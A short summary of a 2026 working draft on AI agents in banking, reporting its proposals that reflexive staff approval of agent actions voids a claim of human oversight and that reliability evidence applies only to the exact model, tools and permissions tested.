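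Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, propose that a bank should lose the right to claim human oversight if its approval logs show that staff approve an AI agent's actions by reflex. They would also treat all evidence of reliability as valid only for the exact combination of model, tools and permissions it came from, and require at least some new testing after any significant change.
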